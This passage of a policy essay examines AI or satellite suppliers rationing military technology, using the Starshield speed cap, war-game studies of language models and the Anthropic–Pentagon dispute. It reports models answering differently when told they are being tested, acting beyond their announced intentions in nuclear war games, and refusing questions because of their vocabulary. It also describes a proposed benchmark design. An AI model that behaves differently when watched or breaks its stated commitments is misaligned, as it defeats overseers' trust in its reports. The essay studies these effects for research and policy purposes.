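The speed cap cuts the satellite link when a drone flies above a certain speed. The drone can still fly faster, but the pilot loses the connection.

That choice affects interceptors most. Russia's jet-powered attack drones fly at up to 500 km/h, according to Engadget's *Zelenskyy says Starshield has been slowed again, endangering Ukraine's defense*. An interceptor flying at 160 km/h falls almost six kilometres further behind a drone at that top speed every minute. Ukrainian sources say their terminals need to work at 450 km/h or more. Older propeller-driven drones are much slower, and other interceptors can still catch them.

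Mid-range strike drones fly at roughly twice the capped speed, according to Korshak. A 150-kilometre flight at 160 km/h instead of 320 takes 56 minutes instead of 28, which gives Russian gunners twice as long to shoot the drone down. If the drone exceeds the cap and flies without a link, its pilot can't steer it into a moving truck or train.

The cap doesn't affect terminals in trenches or command posts, because they don't move. Short-range attack drones are also unaffected, because they use ordinary radio over about 15 kilometres. The Ukrainian firm Wild Hornets said its Sting interceptors still worked, since their satellite terminals stay on the ground.

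It is much harder to say how many people the cap harmed. Ukraine's air force put its interception rate at about 80 per cent in early October, but there is no comparable figure for the following weeks. Zelensky says that some Russian drones got through because interceptors were too slow, and that the restrictions are "helping the Russians kill more Ukrainians". UA.News' *Disruptions to Starshield's operations* reports that the Institute for the Study of War expects the disruption to hamper Ukrainian counterattacks. The institute cites two Ukrainian military sources for the lost drones and cancelled missions, probably the same two who spoke to The Kyiv Independent. The cap very likely did some harm, because the mechanism is clear, but nearly all the evidence of how much comes from one side in the war.

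### Who gave the order?

Reuters reported on 15 October that the order had come from inside the White House. Two US officials and a Western official said Defense Department leaders had received a message that Ukraine's service needed to be slowed. The officials didn't name the person who decided.

Five days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had personally ordered the slowdown. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Korea Times' *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine's military, WSJ reports* (2026), but CBS News cited its own sources for the same claim in *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*. Four sources told The Telegraph that Musk had suggested the restriction and Trump had agreed.

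The people and the company involved have said this in public:

| Who | When | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | Mid-October | The US government owns and controls Starshield, so the military and ultimately the president decide any limits |
| Trump | 16 October | "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon" |
| Pete Hegseth, US defence secretary | 20 October | Washington has not withdrawn access; Ukraine has to comply with the terms of service |
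| Rubio | 21 October | Decisions about Starlink are for SpaceX and Musk, not the White House |
| Musk | 24 October | Ukraine broke Starlink's terms by using it for offensive strikes, and "that loophole was closed last week" |
| SpaceX | October and November | There are no restrictions; the company blamed a technical problem, and later said that nothing had changed |
| Rubio | 2 December | Starshield is under US control, but the contracts are not final and it is not yet operating |

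The newspapers' accounts are easier to reconcile than the official ones. Reuters, the Wall Street Journal and the Telegraph could all be right if Musk proposed the cap, someone in the White House agreed, and the Pentagon heard about it from the White House. This explanation is a guess based on anonymous sources, but John Cornyn, a Republican senator, thought it unlikely that Musk would have acted without at least the White House's tacit agreement, according to Antena 3's *WSJ*.

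SpaceX's denial is hard to believe for October, because Musk spoke of closing a loophole the week the trouble began, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump had asked him to lift the restrictions. The denial is more credible for November, when almost all the evidence for a new cap came from Ukraine. Musk's charge about Starlink is also questionable. Beskrestnov answered, in The Korea Times' *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal; Musk says Kyiv violated terms* (2026), that the commercial service works only up to 70–90 km/h, so Ukraine is "physically unable" to use it for medium- and long-range attack drones. Rubio's December statement is the oddest, because Ukrainian units had been flying drones on Starshield for months, though he may have meant a new contract.

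Voice of America's *Рубіо* reports that on 1 December a NATO official said the alliance still couldn't establish who was making the decisions. He partly blamed two overlapping systems, which had different limits at different times and places.

This uncertainty made the rationing worse for Ukraine, whatever its purpose. When the United States limited the range of its rockets, Ukraine knew the rule and whom to lobby about it. Under the cap, Ukraine's commanders didn't know how to get full service back. Beskrestnov said "we can only guess" who was deciding, according to Cybernews' *Who cut Ukraine's Starshield access, disrupting drone defense?*.

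If the cap was meant to protect Russian refineries, it could only have done so indirectly, by putting pressure on Ukraine through weakening something else, including the defence of its cities. The drones that attack the refineries don't use Starshield, which doesn't work over Russia. Musk's remark about closing a loophole suggests that the aim was to stop offensive strikes, but the cap was too broad for that because it also took away interceptors.

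### A limit drawn on the map

The version of the cap that Ukraine described in late November looks more reasonable. A supplier that wants to support a country's defence but not its attacks might well leave service unrestricted over territory the country holds and restrict it elsewhere.

Ukraine already can't use Starshield against targets inside Russia, and Zelensky objected that extending a similar limit to occupied land means "partially recognizing the temporarily occupied territories as not ours". The supplier may not intend to take a position on the border, but it has to choose where its software applies the limit.

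He also objected on military grounds that Ukraine's interceptors could no longer catch jet-powered drones over occupied territory, and that it was often too late to stop them once they reached Ukrainian-controlled land. A limit meant to restrict only attacks therefore weakened air defence too.

The AI would meet the same difficulty if it kept A's drones out of B's home region. That limit is right for strike drones, because it protects the villagers there. But if it also applied to interceptors, B's drones could fly undisturbed until they were close to A's cities. The AI should therefore set limits by type of drone as well as by place, and say publicly that a boundary in its software is not a judgment about who owns the region.

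### How Ukraine adapted

Korshak said that the October cap had shut down the mid-range campaign "effectively at the flip of a switch". Some of Ukraine's most successful tactics that year relied on a satellite link that it could neither control nor replace. Even in the months when the service worked perfectly, its army was subject to what political philosophers call domination, meaning that someone else had the power to interfere with it at will.

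Some alternatives appeared quickly. Interceptor crews went back to older radio links. According to the Wall Street Journal, Ukrainian forces used satellite communications from the Israeli firm HiSKY in a November attack on a bridge between Russia and Crimea. That system also works inside Russia, but it needs specialist operators. On 1 December, Ptashka Drones presented a satellite-controlled attack drone with a top speed of 140 km/h, just under the cap, but it would be useless if the cap dropped to 80 km/h again.

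A full replacement is years away. The European Union doesn't expect its own satellite network, IRIS², until 2029. SpaceX and Washington therefore have a lot of leverage now, but each time one of them uses it, Ukraine and its allies have more reason to pay for an alternative. India and Pakistan reacted similarly after the 1965 arms cutoff.

### Where an AI supplier would differ

SpaceX supplies one component of weapons that Ukraine mostly builds itself, so when the link failed, Ukrainian engineers could redesign the drone. If the AI controlled nearly all advanced production and stopped supplying motors and electronics, A's engineers would have much less to work with. But a satellite link stops working as soon as the supplier cuts it and is just as easy to restore, while shells that a fabricator has already made remain usable after the AI stops supplying more.

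Ukraine also had people to appeal to. Members of Congress from both parties demanded explanations, and Senator Richard Blumenthal opened an inquiry. Sikorski reminded Musk that European customers were watching. When service returned in October, Zelensky thanked Congress, the media, the State Department and the president. Their pressure may not have ended the cap, but SpaceX had contracts and about 13 million subscribers to think about, and Trump had an election coming. An AI that decided for itself would have no voters and might have no competitors, so A could complain only to the AI or its developer.

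SpaceX's cap depended on a terminal's speed and location, so it applied to interceptor and bomber drones alike. An AI that flew the drones itself could ration far more precisely by approving each flight separately. It would have no excuse for grounding an air-defence drone by accident, and would bear some responsibility for every flight it approved.

The same precision could make rationing harder to detect. Ukrainian troops noticed the October cap within hours because drones dropped out at a fixed speed, and they could test terminals abroad for comparison. If an AI delayed the reactions of A's interceptors by a fifth of a second, A's pilots might blame the weather or their own training for years.

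The two cases also differ politically. Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion, and many of the states that support it want it to have full service. A also faces an attack, but it rules B's region harshly, so a limit that would be hard to justify for Ukraine might be justified for A.

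## How do language models judge requests for intervention?

So far, people have decided who gets drones, batteries or satellite links in a war. The closest evidence of what an AI might decide comes from experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers describe a crisis to a model and ask it to choose an action or rate its willingness to fight. The models controlled no weapons, so "willingness" here means only the number a model gave in reply.

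### How much does each fact weigh?

Researchers can use a conjoint experiment to test whether a model puts winning above civilian lives, because the model's answer to a direct question might have little to do with how it judges a particular case. They write many versions of one scenario and vary its facts independently. Seven facts with two possible values each give 128 versions. Victory is likely in 64 of them and unlikely in the other 64, and every combination of the other six facts appears once in each half. The difference between the model's average scores for the two halves is therefore the weight it gives to victory.

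Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, ran five such scenarios on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The model played the leader of a nuclear-armed power and rated from 0 to 100 whether it would order an invasion within a month. Chupilkin ran each version 100 times, producing 64,000 answers that averaged 34.9. The average was highest, at 43.4, when an island facing invasion had formally asked the power for military help, and lowest, at 30.4, when the power wanted to seize an island it claimed.

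The experiment didn't vary the request by itself, so this result may not show that models respond to requests. The island was also about to be attacked by a stronger neighbour, and the power had defence commitments in the region. Either of these could have raised the score. Every scenario also ended by asking whether to invade Country B, which in this one was the island that wanted help, so some of the answers may be about invading the island rather than helping it.

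Across the five scenarios, high domestic support added about 26 points and a good chance of victory about 23. International condemnation subtracted 9 points, heavy military losses 8, economic damage 7 and heavy civilian deaths 6. The low weight on civilian deaths is worrying, but the design may make it look lower than it is. "High" civilian deaths meant at least 10,000 in the first month and "low" meant up to 5,000, while the levels for soldiers were at least 10,000 and at most 1,000. A model that already marked a war down for killing 5,000 civilians would have less room to mark it down further at 10,000.

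Chupilkin repeated one scenario, a war over spheres of influence, with four other models. Average scores ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which gave slightly less support for invading when victory was likely. If supply decisions varied this much, A's chance of getting drones might depend more on which model ran the factories than on the content of its request.

### One sentence about a test

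Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, used 20 newer models from 13 developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each played a leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war to make another government change its policy. Five forecasts could each be high or low, which gives 32 versions. Every model rated each version ten times under two conditions, for 12,800 answers in all. The conditions differed by one sentence at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values." (Alignment means, roughly, that an AI acts in line with what people want and value.)

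That sentence lowered the average score from 20.72 to 7.29, and all 20 models became less willing to start the war. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score fell from 26.83 to 0.06, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell by only 5.41 points.

The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect in 17 models without the sentence, while civilian victims had the largest effect in 12 models with it. The table gives the average size of each effect in standard deviations because scores varied less when the sentence was present.

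| Forecast | Effect without the sentence | Effect with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The increase in how much civilian victims counted is small enough to be chance. They moved to the top mainly because everything else, including the deaths of soldiers, counted for less than before.

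This makes a model's stated restraint weak evidence of what it would do. A developer who asks an AI whether it would send strike drones to A may only learn how it answers when it recognises a test. A's defence ministry would not mention a test, and would probably say a good deal about its chances of winning, the factor most of the models weighed most heavily when the prompt did not mention a test.

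Chupilkin says that the result doesn't establish deception. The sentence mentions human values, so it may work by reminding models of them. In that case, the developer could leave it in the AI's instructions permanently. But if models are reacting to the claim that they're being tested, the sentence would work only while the AI believed it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't vary the words "tested", "alignment" and "human values" separately. Both scores also come from answers to a questionnaire, so the higher one doesn't show what a model would do if it really ran factories.

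### What models announce and what they do

Simulated crises let researchers compare a model's stated intentions with its actions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

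Announcements and actions in the war game matched about 70 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had announced when little was at stake. Once a crisis turned nuclear, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of its actions. Bluffing an enemy in a war game differs from misleading a developer, and human leaders bluff too. But an AI supplier would also make announcements to the sides in a war, such as a promise to side B that side A will get only interceptors, and side B would need to know whether it could rely on such promises.

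In 95 per cent of the games, both sides made nuclear signals such as alerts or threats. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini 3 Flash chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because random accidents in the simulation made its chosen action more severe.

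GPT-5.2 changed the most under time pressure. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. Still, A's request also has a deadline, because 300,000 people are trapped, and a test that gave the AI unlimited time might make it look more cautious than it would be under a deadline.

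None of the three models ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. That is alarming in a national leader. But every game had a winner, and a supplier has nothing to win, so these results are better evidence about an AI that fights for A than about one that supplies the technology A requests.

Earlier models also escalated. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reported that most of the models in its war games escalated even when no conflict had begun, and that they tended to get into arms races. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of that experiment with one small model, Mistral 7B. Telling it to write down ways to de-escalate before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and making its answers less random cut the score by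 48 per cent.

The paper concludes that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. The effect of the added instructions is encouraging for a developer that controls them, but it also shows that fewer than fifty words can change a model's conduct. If A or B found a similarly short text with the opposite effect, they would have a strong reason to include it in their requests.

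### Firm on nuclear weapons, unsteady on crises

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. They varied which country the model was advising and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

Twenty-five of the scenarios were about proliferation. In these, the models had to advise whether a state should try to acquire nuclear weapons, and every model advised against it at least 99 per cent of the time. These scenarios are the closest to A's request for fabricators, because they concern a technology that would change what a state can do for decades. But they involve a state seeking the technology itself rather than an outsider providing it. A treaty also forbids most states to acquire nuclear weapons,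 and since no such treaty covers drones or fabricators, there is little reason to expect models to be as firm about them.

The models were much less consistent when asked how far to escalate a crisis. ERNIE, from the Chinese firm Baidu, chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent of its answers, and GLM, another Chinese model, in 23 per cent. Nearly all of these were threats. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent it recommended a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others. An AI this inconsistent about supplies might refuse A on Monday and agree on Tuesday although nothing had changed, so A would soon learn to repeat refused requests.

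For three of the models, the nuclear share rose by 4 to 8 percentage points when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. Governments and rebels at war often say their survival is at stake, sometimes truthfully.

Jensen and colleagues also checked whether their fixed options left out answers that models would otherwise give. In the arms-control scenarios, a model could only recommend cooperating or not cooperating. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of these scenarios, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. Rationing is also a conditional answer, so a test that offered only "supply" or "refuse" would probably miss it.

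### Does it matter which country is asking?

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven publicly downloadable models for bias, using 5,600 pairs of prompts that were identical except that the countries' names were swapped. The prompts described future war crimes, acts of aggression and other violations. For example, Russia attacked Ukraine in one prompt, and Ukraine attacked Russia in the same way in the other. The models had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, or argue for one side.

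Another AI model scored the difference between the two replies on a scale from 0 to 15, and two people checked a sample. Rewording a prompt without swapping any names also changed the replies, so the useful comparison is between countries in conflict or tension and a control group of invented or uncontroversial countries. Every model treated the first group less evenly, by 0.5 to 2.1 points.

Some of the unevenness came from one-sided refusals. In 22 per cent of the pairs from the first group, Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese model, rejected the scenario as false for only one of the two countries. If an AI deciding which side to supply believed A's report that B had shelled a hospital but dismissed the same accusation from B against A, it would favour A without having weighed their causes.

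However, a country's name also carries information about its record. An exporter is supposed to consider that record, and two armies accused of the same act may have very different ones. Abboud and colleagues accept that some of the differences may reflect how plausible a scenario seems. A's name alone is not a reason, so a supplier should be able to say which part of A's record changed its answer, such as earlier bombings of markets.

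In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) used 722 United Nations Security Council records to compare four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, with what countries did. In one test, a model voted as each permanent member on 66 rejected resolutions, and the researchers compared its votes with the real ones. Across all five tests, the models leaned against China and Russia and towards Britain, France and the United States.

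Some of the tests are less convincing than others. In one, the researchers told the models that a veto had blocked resolutions that had actually passed, and asked who had probably cast it. The models mostly named Russia. But that is a sensible guess, because Russia, counting the Soviet Union, has cast more vetoes than any other member.

Other studies differ on who benefits. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), which shares several researchers with the nuclear benchmark, also found that recommendations depended on the country. According to Elbaum and Panter, its models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. In the nuclear benchmark, models chose nuclear options least often for the United States, at about 10 per cent, and most often for North Korea, at 31 per cent. Both findings could be true, since a model might expect Washington to use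 conventional force readily but rarely make nuclear threats. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of military targeting, found that regional bias was rarely statistically significant and that the choice of model mattered most. All the models it tested selected some civilian targets.

Language may matter as well as nationality. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave models a fixed crisis between two invented countries and changed only the language of the prompt. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The AI might therefore answer A and B differently if they made the same request in different languages.

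These studies give good reason to expect some unequal treatment, but they don't show whether a given AI would favour A or B. To find out, its developer would have to test it on that particular war.

### How often do models refuse military questions?

Language models seldom refuse to answer questions about the rules of war. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested roughly 20 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on US manuals on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. One is about what limits an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. Only six models refused any question. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused the most, at nine questions (1.7 per cent). Accuracy ranged from 81 to 95 per cent.

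These models might refuse A more often than they refused the questions. The researchers had screened the questions to avoid violence, so that words about killing wouldn't set off safety filters. Explaining the rule on proportionality is also much less risky than sending 200 drones. A model might answer all 519 questions and still turn down an order for weapons, perhaps because its developer's rules forbid weapons work.

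The few refusals followed no obvious principle. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused some questions about when troops may fire, apparently because of terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent". Qwen 3 Next 80B refused questions about the law of neutrality, which an AI dealing with A and B would need to understand. An AI that refused requests because of their vocabulary could reject an honest request for "interceptors" and accept a disguised one for "agricultural aircraft".

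### The missing test

These experiments test models on whether to invade, how far to escalate, whom to blame or what the rules are. None has a model divide arms, transport or factories between two sides at war, and no other published test appears to do so. The closest may be *PowerBench* (2026), which studies bias in how models handle requests that would shift power.

Some tests of how models allocate resources exist outside war. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), a model repeatedly chooses which recipient gets the next task, and must balance total output against equal shares. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) compares models' and people's judgments about the fair division of goods that can't be split. The recipients in these tests don't use what they get to attack one another. Equal shares might be fair among heirs, but an AI that gave A and B a fabricator each could make their war bloodier.

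The worked case suggests what a better test would vary:

| Fact | Versions | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Fabricators, drones or civilian transport | Whether the model is more careful with more dangerous goods |
| Who wants them | A recognised government or an armed movement | How much legal status counts |
| Who attacked | The side that wants the goods or its enemy | How much just cause counts |
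| Treatment of civilians | Harsh or decent | Whether a good cause excuses a bad record |
| Request | The side has asked, or the AI is considering an offer | What a request adds by itself |
| Foreign help | The enemy has a backer or has none | Whether the model would offset outside help |
| Other suppliers | Several or none | Whether a near-monopoly makes the model more or less willing |
| Names | Real countries or invented ones | Whether the model favours particular countries |
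| Mention of a test | Present or absent | How far its answers depend on being watched |

Eight of these facts have two versions and the goods have three, which makes 768 combinations. Ten answers to each combination would make 7,680 answers per model, fewer than Chupilkin collected for a single scenario in 2025.

Most of the 768 cases have no agreed answer, but some patterns in a model's answers would be clearly bad. Which side attacked should affect a decision about strike drones but make almost no difference to a decision about seats to evacuate trapped civilians. A model that refused both kinds of request equally often would be treating rescue like supplying weapons. Swapping two invented names in a case should not change the model's answer.

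The model should answer in its own words before researchers classify its reply as supplying one side, supplying both, rationing, refusing both or referring the decision. Otherwise the test would hide any conditions the model would attach. The test should also require the model to act. Researchers could give it a simulated factory with limited output and a month of messages from A and B, some of them false, then compare its deliveries with the policy it stated at the start. On day ten, A might move its own guns towards B's region, and the researchers could check whether the model stopped deliveries as it had threatened.

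The same cases should go to people who license arms exports, run relief operations or have lived through a war like this one. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, so they could show that the models disagreed with one another but could not tell whether experts would have disagreed as much.

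## Who should decide: the AI, its developer or a government?

Even if an AI's answers matched those of the most experienced relief workers and licensing officials, it might not be entitled to decide what A and B get, because good judgment does not by itself give it the authority to decide.

The AI itself probably has the best information, because it can read both sides' messages and track every delivery. It can also answer within a minute and doesn't have to win elections. But voters can't remove it if it judges badly, and if copies of one model run every factory, they will all make the same mistake at once.

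The developer knows how its model fails, often before its customers do. And a company that may never refuse a customer has to serve whoever pays. But nobody in A or B chose the developer to make this decision, and it has money at stake.

The government with jurisdiction over the factories answers to voters and courts, and international law already holds it responsible for arms it licenses. But its voters don't live in A or B, and it might even back B.

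An international body could give the countries around A a say and bind many suppliers at once. The UN Security Council is a poor model because any of its five permanent members can block a decision, and B's backer may be one of them or have an ally among them. International bodies work better when states agree on the rule before they need it. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply has failed, though no comparable reserve exists for air defence. A country qualifies for the fuel if it can't buy any elsewhere and has kept to its inspection agreements, so the agency doesn't have to decide whether it approves of that country's government.

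### The two uses Anthropic refused

In 2026 a developer and a government fought openly over this question. According to the federal court ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Northern District of California, 2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a person.

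In the autumn of 2025, the department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly explained why two days after meeting Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that in a few cases AI can undermine democratic values instead of defending them.

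Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons is mostly technical. He thought today's models weren't reliable enough to choose targets alone, though fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. His objection to surveillance is moral and legal. The US government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei thought this was lawful only because the law hadn't caught up with AI.

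At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth had called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, under which the government can compel firms to supply it. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied his company was a danger, while the second implied its product was essential.

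### The ban and the phase-out

At 3:47 that afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March he made the designation formal under two laws.

Both men also allowed a phase-out of up to six months, during which Anthropic had to keep serving the department. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. Amodei had already offered to keep the service running until a replacement was ready.

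The phase-out suggests that the department didn't expect immediate sabotage. But it may still have had concerns and needed time to replace software across an army. The phase-out also shows that a developer may have little real freedom to withdraw. If Anthropic had wanted to stop at once, a government willing to prosecute could probably have made it continue. If an AI company refused to equip A, its own government might order it to do so.

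### Two courts

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic has no access to Claude once it runs on the department's systems. Lin found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism without first giving it a chance to respond. The law at issue covers only the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic didn't fit that description. The day after the formal designation, Under Secretary of War Emil Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Lin added that the department may buy its AI from any supplier it likes.

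In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), however, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one on 25 September. That law covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product's design or operation. The majority held that training Claude to decline certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

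The majority was also persuaded by the danger that Claude might refuse a request in the middle of an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government cited one agency where Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions, and that the court found it reasonable to fear that such a refusal could lead to deaths. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic later fixed the problem. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law required malice too.

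Katsas's reading of "manipulate" seems too broad, since every developer trains its models to refuse something. Seventeen former national security officials made a similar point when they asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that no company can keep its products safe if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a ban (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). But the court's practical worry is sound, because a commander has to know before a battle what a tool won't do. Anthropic's two written limits met that need quite well, since the department could read them and plan around them. The unplanned refusals at the health agency were a better reason for concern.

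Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

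### Amodei's principle and Lewin's

Jeremy Lewin, an under secretary at the State Department, gave the best statement of the government's principle. He said a contract can limit military AI by referring to existing laws and policies, which elected institutions have made and can change, or by setting limits that a company and its chief executive interpret for themselves. He argued that the second approach gives control over military systems to someone voters cannot remove.

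One piece of evidence supports his worry. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other part in operations, and the company couldn't see how the department used Claude or block any use. Still, nobody should have to phone a company for permission during a missile attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty an army can't plan for.

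Lewin also answers Amodei's point about outdated law by saying that Congress should change it. Amodei can reply that he doesn't have to sell surveillance tools while Congress decides, just as a printer may turn down a lawful commission and the customer can go to another printer.

Both men can therefore be right when there are several suppliers. Hegseth had others, so Anthropic's refusal was hardly a veto. Lewin's principle explains why the department might reject Anthropic's terms, but not why it should try to stop aircraft makers from doing unrelated business with the company.

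Lewin's argument becomes much stronger if one company's factories make nearly all advanced goods, because the company's terms of use would then work like laws that no legislature had passed. But the same argument counts against letting Washington decide when the customer is A. American law is made by American institutions, in which A's citizens have no vote, and people in B's region may have no vote anywhere.

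Developers aren't impartial between countries either. Amodei writes that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and that he wants AI to help democracies defeat autocratic adversaries. That policy is defensible, but it means A and B would be applying to a supplier that already favors some countries and opposes others.

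### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two forbidden uses and a third, high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract permits "all lawful purposes". It bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

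The last condition looks weak, because the department writes its own policy. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes can't loosen the limits. For technical control, OpenAI also runs the models only on cloud servers, behind safety software that it operates and updates, and involves its own staff with security clearances.

If this account is accurate, the department let OpenAI have more control than it had refused to give Anthropic. Anthropic had a written promise that it could enforce only by ending the contract or suing. OpenAI could change the filter on a running service, which is closer to SpaceX's power over its satellite links. The arrangement formally satisfies Lewin, since the limits refer to public law, but a company still runs the software that applies them. Outsiders can't check much of this. The Intercept (2026)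 complained in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that came out in September through a public records lawsuit. The document called for OpenAI to develop "Mission Models" for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this was an early draft from the Pentagon, that it had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract doesn't include it.

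The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually called the document "not the final version". The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. OpenAI's denial may well be true, but outsiders cannot confirm it because neither the company nor the government has released the full signed text.

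Even as a draft, the clause shows that the department wanted the models to refuse fewer requests, but it gives no examples of which ones. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI engineer, thinks it probably meant few safeguards or none. But the department could also have wanted a model that answers a bomb-disposal team's questions when a public chatbot would refuse, and few people would object to that.

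### What the developers tell their models

Developers also publish documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic issued a constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI revised its Model Spec several times in 2025.

| | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | OpenAI's Model Spec (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Never give serious help towards biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons that could kill large numbers | Never facilitate the creation of biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, or war crimes |
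| Concentrating power | Never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control | Keep humanity in control of AI; no use for mass surveillance or for eroding civic participation |
| Refusing | Claude may decline as a conscientious objector, even if Anthropic asks | Refuse what the rules forbid; if two top-level principles conflict, default to inaction |
| Acting alone | No deception, sabotage or resistance to shutdown; for now, no unauthorised whistleblowing | No goals beyond its instructions; no gathering resources for itself, no enforcing of law or morality |

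Neither text has an absolute rule about ordinary weapons such as A's drones. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh requests for them, and to judge power by whether people gained it through a fair process, whether courts or elections can check it, and whether they use it openly. A's government might meet these standards in its capital but not in B's region.

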